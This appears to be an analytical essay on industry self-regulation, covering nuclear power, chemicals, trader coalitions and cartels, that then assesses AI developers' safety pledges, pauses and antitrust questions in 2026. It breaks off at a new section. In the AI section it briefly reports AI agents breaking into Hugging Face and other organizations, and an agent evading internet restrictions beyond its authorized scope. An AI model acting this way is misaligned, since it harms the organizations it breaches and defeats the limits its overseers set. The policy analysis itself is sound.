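Under industry self-regulation, firms agree on rules that go beyond the law and check, with varying strictness, that members follow them. Members watch and punish one another, as in reciprocity, but they do so to protect a shared reputation. How well this works seems to depend on who can inspect the members, what a violator loses, how many members there are, whether one firm's accident would hurt them all, and whether a government regulator backs the arrangement.

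### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The fullest account of how INPO works is *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The chapter quotes *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a history of INPO, in which officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident.

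After Three Mile Island, the utilities feared one another's mistakes because a reactor accident anywhere can damage the whole industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, writes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States. The Price-Anderson Act limits what an operator owes after an accident. Devanney, a blogger who thinks the industry's self-regulator, INPO, is far more effective than the government regulator, argues that the act also made the plants insurers of one another.

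The risk of accidents at other utilities does not give a utility more reason to make its own plants safer. Suppose each of 26 utilities has a 0.5 percent chance a year of an accident that costs every one of them 100. Each expects to lose 13 a year, but only 0.5 of that comes from its own plants. A utility that could halve its own risk for 1 a year would save only 0.25, so it would have no financial reason to do so. But if all 26 did the same work, each would save 6.5. The utilities therefore had good reason to pay for a body that could make all of them do the work.

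#### Inspections, grades and insurance

By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Because INPO matched the industry's salaries, it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

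INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had given none since the late 1980s. Executives who learned that a plant was struggling could offer to lend it staff, since an accident there would hurt them too. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1, about 40 percent of the total.

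Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff could read the grades and charged well-rated sites less. By 2011 no utility had tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had found equally strict oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

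INPO membership was cheap compared with what it could save. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Dues at that level would pay for themselves if INPO prevented about one such shutdown per reactor every decade.

The NRC, which can close a plant, backed INPO. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them when it found serious problems at a plant. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984 onwards, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the company's responses did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel assembled by INPO condemned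 it as seriously flawed. In 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

Pressure from INPO had not been enough to fix Peach Bottom before the NRC closed it. But if the rest of the industry had not turned against the plant's managers, they might have stayed in charge when it restarted.

#### How much did INPO achieve?

Plants did become safer. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly over three decades, and that a measure of workers' radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. He also describes a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

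Over the same period, the operators gained decades of experience, and regulation grew stricter after Three Mile Island. Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid interruptions, since a plant that runs without them sells more electricity. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a paper on the chemical industry, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the lack of non-members makes the effects of self-regulation hard to identify in concentrated industries generally.

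The absence of accidents is weaker evidence than it seems because accidents are so rare. About a hundred reactors ran for 46 years, or some 4,600 reactor-years. If INPO had made no difference and the risk had always been one accident in 4,600 reactor-years, the chance of no accident would still have been 37 percent. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence because there were many more shutdowns to count.

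The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily check, because INPO shares its assessments with the utilities but not with the public. In a 2017 letter to the NRC, *NRC's Engineering Inspections*, the group calls effective, independent regulation the public's best protection against safety declines.

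New reactor companies may weaken the arrangement. In April 2026 every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, but only one of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place says that INPO has had little communication with a group of new vendors, many of which make such reactors. A start-up that has never run a plant has no INPO grade to protect and less to lose from shutdowns, though it may still need an insurer.

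The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator, as it did at Peach Bottom, fewer government inspections could weaken the self-regulation that is supposed to replace them.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Canadian firms had launched a program of higher standards, Responsible Care, in 1985. In 1989 the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the program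 a condition of membership.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices rather than results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel members but had never done so, and competition law limited the other penalties it could use.

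Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected that executives would shame laggards at industry meetings, and that companies would adopt new norms and share what they had learned about cutting pollution. Others expected dirty firms to join to improve their reputation and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The program included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

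Firms that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in one type of analysis they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but this second method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. Members kept to their earlier pace, so the acceleration came from firms outside the program, possibly because the program drew critics' attention to them.

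#### Firms that choose to join

Firms chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. The program will look worse than it is if companies join for help because they struggle to clean up, and better than it is if they would have cleaned up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using the fact that a company usually joins with all its plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants that joined for reasons like this pollute less than similar plants outside the program, the program is probably the cause.

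They found no such improvement. In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, and in several estimates it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. Their final estimate, published in 2013 and based on more plants, was that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

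Simple averages would have suggested the opposite. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent among others. The advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants. The claims in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), such as a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, are poor evidence that the program works because they don't compare members with anyone else.

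The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that taking part improved safety. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and endangers its workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. Companies had reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions even if nobody would punish them for ignoring it.

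#### Outside certification

From 2005 the program required members to have an outside auditor certify them, which seemed to address the main criticism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Certification may have come too late to improve on companies' earlier gains in accident prevention. The pollution result is harder to excuse, since auditors can check only what a program asks for, and this one had traditionally asked for good management practices, not lower emissions.

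The association's purpose may also have mattered. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, but a chemical company that pollutes a river loses mainly its reputation. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect that reputation by improving public perception instead of reducing pollution. The oil spill commission had a similar worry about the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of lobbying against stricter safety rules. *Changing Business as Usual* therefore recommended that any safety body for offshore drilling operate separately from the institute.

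### Traders and cartels

Traders enforced agreements among themselves as early as the eleventh century, when Jewish merchants from the Maghreb, in North Africa, sent goods across the Mediterranean to agents who could easily have stolen them. The economist Avner Greif argued from the merchants' surviving papers that they could trust their agents because no member of their coalition would hire an agent who had cheated another member.

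A group of merchants can deter cheating much more strongly than a single merchant can. Suppose an agent earns 1 more per round than he could elsewhere, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If he cheats and the whole group refuses to hire him again, he loses 9 in present value. If only his victim dismisses him and another merchant hires him a round later, he loses 0.9. For the same pay, the group can deter thefts ten times as large.

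Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, argue that no such coalition existed and that none of Greif's examples demonstrates one. They also say the merchants used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with outsiders. Replying to an earlier draft, Greif (2008) had written in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than 1 percent of the documents' content concerned any legal activity. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that the documents survive too selectively to show how important the law was. In a longer reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif quotes their earlier claim that the evidence showed widespread use of the legal system.

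Greif's count does not settle the matter, because the threat of a lawsuit can keep an agent honest without anyone going to court. His critics have the same difficulty, since an effective threat of collective ostracism would also leave few traces. Both sides accept that a merchant's own dealings with an agent gave the agent a reason to behave honestly. They disagree about whether merchants who had lost nothing would join in punishing a dishonest agent, as an industry body asks its members to do.

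Price cartels can't enforce their agreements in court, because the agreements are illegal. But Levenstein and Suslow found in their 2006 survey that cartels last about five years on average, although some collapse quickly and others last much longer. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* reports a similar pattern among 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average and about twenty at most, and around a fifth ended within three months. If every cartel had faced the same constant risk of collapse, only about 6 percent would have ended that soon. Some of the short cartels may have been agreements over a single contract, but the pattern also fits the theory that starting to cooperate is harder than continuing.

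These figures cover only the cartels that authorities caught. Most estimates collected in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share caught at between 10 and 33 percent. Nobody knows how long the rest lasted. Authorities also ended some cartels early, and Levenstein and Suslow found in 2011 that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when enforcement against international cartels increased.

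### Which features made the difference?

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care | Maghribi traders, as Greif describes them | Price cartels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could inspect | Expert staff and peers from other plants | Each firm itself, then outside auditors from 2005 | Merchants, by exchanging news | Members, in secret |
| What a violator lost | Standing, cheaper insurance, and in serious cases permission to run | Very little in practice | All future work within the group | Cartel profits, in a price war |
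| Members | 26 utilities in 2010 | 130 to 160 chemical firms in the 1990s | One community of traders | Six on average among prosecuted cartels |
| Would one member's lapse hurt all? | Yes, severely | Yes, mostly through reputation | Mainly the merchant it cheated | Yes, through lost sales |
| Regulator or court in reserve | A regulator that could close plants | Pollution laws, but little link to the codes | Courts, though their importance is disputed | None, and the law was hostile |
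| Result | Safer plants, but the cause is uncertain | No fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents | Long-distance trade, but the coalition is disputed | Five years on average, with many early failures |

The nuclear power and chemical industries both set up self-regulatory bodies after an accident at one company had damaged all the others. This shared danger helps explain why firms start to regulate themselves, but not why self-regulation worked better for nuclear power than for chemicals.

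The chemical and nuclear programs differed most clearly in what a violator lost. They also differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot prove that penalties were decisive, so changes within each industry are more informative. Responsible Care, the chemical program, added outside audits without a clear improvement on average. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, expert inspectors described the problems in detail for years, but the company's leadership changed only after the NRC had closed the plant. In both cases, better information achieved little until someone could penalize a violator for what it revealed.

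Andrew King reaches a similar view in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He finds that effective programs discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. He also cites a federal report's conclusion that his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the later studies of certification give little reason to think the program has achieved it.

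The oil spill commission describes two cases in which government left an industry to regulate itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to properly assess the risks of the housing market. Electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after political opposition had blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often self-regulation fails.

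Competition probably mattered too. King and Lenox cite Rees's observation that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities. A utility that neglected maintenance could save money but could not easily win its neighbors' customers. If a lone corner-cutter in the running example earned 3.5 instead of 5, the minimum δ needed to sustain mutual care would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Chemical companies and AI developers compete much more directly, so their industry bodies have to restrain a stronger temptation to cut corners.

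Cartels show that competitors can sometimes restrain one another without a regulator, and even against the law. But when one member cheats, the others lose sales, so they have reason to look for the cheat and punish it. A chemical company loses no sales when another company's plant pollutes a river, and may never hear of the pollution unless it becomes a scandal. Safety bodies therefore have to create a motive to investigate, which cartel members already have.

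This evidence comes from very few cases. The nuclear industry is the only clear success, and it has no comparison group. Responsible Care is a single program, though King and Lenox had thousands of plants to study. Industries that regulate themselves are also unusual. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that they had appeared only where the public and the government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. Industries with better reputations, and those whose firms never agreed on a code, are missing from the record. Nuclear power had strong penalties, expert inspection, few members and weak competition all at once, so this evidence cannot show which of them an industry could do without.

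## Have AI developers' safety pledges held under competition?

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and in most cases no regulator can punish them for breaking one. Their handling of those promises under competition is the most direct evidence of whether reciprocity and reputation can restrain them.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, named five factors that would make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the others are to take care. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the running example.

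| Factor | In the running example | What might bring it about among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A expects B to be careful | Evidence about B's testing |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays more than 3 | Customers who pay extra for safer systems |
| Low exposure | The only careful firm earns more than 0 | Precautions that cost little time |
| Low advantage | A lone corner-cutter earns less than 5 | Fines, lawsuits or lost contracts |
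| Shared downside | Mutual corner-cutting pays less than 1 | Accidents that hurt every developer |

In a single meeting, trusting B would not be enough to keep A careful. But if fines reduced the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 5 to 2, A would do better by being careful if it thought B was more than 50 percent likely to be careful. If a firm that was careful alone also earned 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one in three.

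Askell and her co-authors also expected trust and distrust to reinforce themselves. If a company visibly trusts a rival more, the rival has a reason to trust it more in return, and if it visibly trusts the rival less, the rival has a reason to do the same. They thought cooperation would be harder when the leading companies were closely matched, because each would then gain more by cutting corners.

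### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting the models' capabilities. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

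The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the companies that scored zero on model-weight security barely develop models of their own. But customers had to rely on the same public record, so keeping a promise in private earned a company no more trust than breaking it. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them.

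The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Membership may have made them more careful, or the largest companies may have more staff to write reports and more outsiders reading those reports. The study cannot separate these explanations or show which precautions the companies would have taken without the pledge.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks defining the risks they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. It is harder to test the promise to stop than to check whether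 a framework exists, because that promise matters only when a company cannot make a model safe enough and a rival may be about to release something similar.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks include a matching clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the rival.

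The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It stated that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field adopts them, and that DeepMind's adoption might therefore depend on what other developers did.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This goes further than a matching clause because Anthropic need not pause even if the competitor close behind it is careful.

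Supporters of such terms can present them as a warning, because rivals have less to gain by cutting corners if they expect a response. Publishing a clause also lets rivals know in advance what will provoke a response, a form of clarity that Axelrod found in successful strategies.

Matching clauses can also let developers out of their pledges. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 percent chance each year of releasing an unsafe system, whatever the others do. Without matching clauses, four developers would remain careful after the first breach. If all five have such clauses and use them, that breach would end restraint across the industry. The chance of at least one breach is about 23 percent a year, so restraint would last a little over four years on average. A mistaken report of a breach could have the same effect.

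There is a serious argument for letting developers relax their pledges when a rival has already released a system that can help make weapons, because Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards on a similar system then prevent less harm. But the argument fails for dangers such as loss of control, if each additional careless developer adds to the risk.

Which effect dominates probably depends on the details of the clause. A clause deters best when a specific and verifiable act triggers it, and it does least damage when the company also states what would make it restore the safeguard. Tit for tat has both features, which Anthropic's new condition lacks because it depends on the size of a lead that rivals can only estimate.

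OpenAI's charter has long promised that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define a careful project or what counts as close. A rival therefore could not rely on the promise when deciding how fast to develop AI.

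### When one developer paused, did the others slow down?

At Davos at the start of the year, Hassabis and Amodei gave conditional support for a pause. Amodei added that a pause by everyone would be "better for the world", according to Fudenberg and Koh. A month later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The two positions are consistent, since in both cases Anthropic was willing to stop only if its close rivals did.

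In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. None of them promised to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In terms of the five factors, the statement could raise trust without changing any payoff.

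The actual pauses began in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Developer | What it held back | Main reason | What rivals did around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | The break-in and the hacking skills of its next model | Anthropic held back some training too, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 |
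| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier training for several weeks | Security and alignment, after its own models had breached three organizations | OpenAI was partly paused, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had got around internet restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
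| Anthropic, November | The start of training its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Time to improve security and alignment | Google had just released another Gemini 4 model |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The two pauses were probably not reciprocal, because each company was dealing with failures of its own models and would probably have paused even if the other had not. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, released a new model on August 12, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, a day after announcing its pause.

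OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20 and became public around September 25. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, before OpenAI disclosed the pause, so the launch can't have been a response to it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, but such a model takes months to build, so Google must have started work on it before the pause.

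These launches show that rivals carried on as planned, but not that any of them added computing power or brought work forward because OpenAI had stopped. Outsiders rarely see such decisions until the resulting model appears.

#### The September essay and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up, citing the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. It proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the evaluators on its own. Amodei wanted the other companies to join in limiting the pace of development and governments to help.

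Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited his company's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump refused. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

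Admitting the evaluators is the clearest case of one developer matching another's restraint. It takes almost no time away from development, so Anthropic would not have fallen behind if OpenAI had refused. A real slowdown would set a developer back much more if nobody followed, and the replies on that contained agreement in principle but no joint schedule.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A leader has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking, which gives rivals a reason to discount the proposal even if it is sincere.

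#### A delay that nobody had forced

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company's progress did not satisfy him. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require.

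This pause was closer to a true opening move than the earlier ones, because Anthropic was not repairing a particular failure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. In the worked example of pacing, if one unit of time is ten years, a racing firm that stopped for six weeks while its rival raced on would earn about 2.3 percent less from then on. That is a modest loss for testing whether rivals will respond, though it grows with each repetition.

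The delay also did not affect Anthropic's current products. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on November 18. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that Amodei hopes competitors will copy his measures. But any response to the delay would take months to appear.

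Suppose a developer starts out 50 percent sure that a rival reciprocates restraint. A reciprocating rival would visibly slow after 60 percent of the developer's pauses, and any other rival would do so after 10 percent, for reasons of its own. After three pauses with no visible slowing, the developer should be only about 8 percent sure, just below the 9 percent that A needed, at a δ of 0.855, for starting careful to be worth the risk. The pauses of August and September justify a much smaller drop in trust, though. A company that stops to fix its own fault is not offering its rivals mutual restraint, so their lack of response is only weak evidence of how they would treat such an offer.

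Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose 5 percent on the day, Actualno reports, citing CNBC. Shareholders may have valued the caution, but they may also have expected the law Amodei proposed to burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. A single day's trading in a volatile first month is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that reputation has already made other developers more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Recruits can thus impose the same penalty as well-informed employees, but before they are hired. The only evidence for this effect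 is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem a good fit, and argues that Anthropic's speed also draws rivals into racing toward more powerful systems.

#### The White House accord

The accord is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments, but it now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

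Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they could not check much of what companies promised in 2023. It is less clear whether the auditors' findings reach anyone who could penalize a company, and the milestones add no limit on the speed of development.

### Could developers lawfully agree to slow down?

A pact among American developers faces a legal obstacle that Axelrod's players did not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

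Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could place a joint slowdown in the first group, as an agreement to restrict output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable. Felstead thinks the most useful safety measure available could be a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety test and then all stop, but that a court could easily see this as an output restriction.

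Joint punishment is legally risky too. In the 1930s, American dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941 and said the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state had outlawed the copying. In 1985 the Court was more lenient toward a cooperative of office-supply retailers that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled anything the member needed to compete. By that reasoning, the sanctions that would deter best are the most likely to be illegal, and developers could expel a corner-cutter from a discussion group more safely than they could cut off its chips.

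#### The lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the rival executives' endorsements as acceptance. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked documents, and they do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

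Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

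A court may well reject this claim. Public agreement that the industry should slow down falls well short of a contract to do so, and rivals may lawfully watch one another and respond, as tit for tat requires. But the suit makes it riskier for firms to talk, and talking is one of the few ways firms that distrust each other can start cooperating.

#### Safe harbors, and whether to wait for one

Felstead sets out several ways to protect cooperation on safety:

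- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages and guarantees the rule of reason for joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would allow restrictions that demonstrably reduced risk, for a limited time and subject to review.
- Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.
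- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a section on AI safety.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carried it out.

Only the first would clearly cover a joint pause. The second covers information, and the last two depend on officials' views, and officials have shown little enthusiasm. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected on similar grounds, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few commercially aligned companies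 should not write the rules behind a waiver.

Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, both say companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees about joint testing and sharing information on threats, but regards a pact to slow innovation as legally fragile. Altman's reply therefore holds for evaluators, monitoring and each company's own pauses, but not for joint limits on speed, which were the reason Amodei wanted a waiver.

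The law thus puts a company at more risk for offering to match its rivals' caution than for matching their cuts to safeguards. A developer that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has done so is deciding alone, but one that promised to wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, provided its main rivals did too, would come much closer to making the kind of public offer that the four consumers are suing over.

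A statute that imposed the wait on every frontier developer would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree to anything, and it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would mainly protect Anthropic and other incumbents, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Congress could answer part of that objection by applying the wait only to the most capable models, which few newcomers can build. The Democrats' majority in Congress from January may make a law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

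## What happens to restraint when there is a last round or a very large prize?

A pledge between rivals, including AI developers, holds only while whoever breaks it stands to lose in later rounds. This restraint can fail when everyone knows which round is the last, when the contest may end at any moment, when one round offers an unusually large gain, or when the contest ends with a prize that corner-cutting makes easier to win.

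### A last round that everyone can see coming

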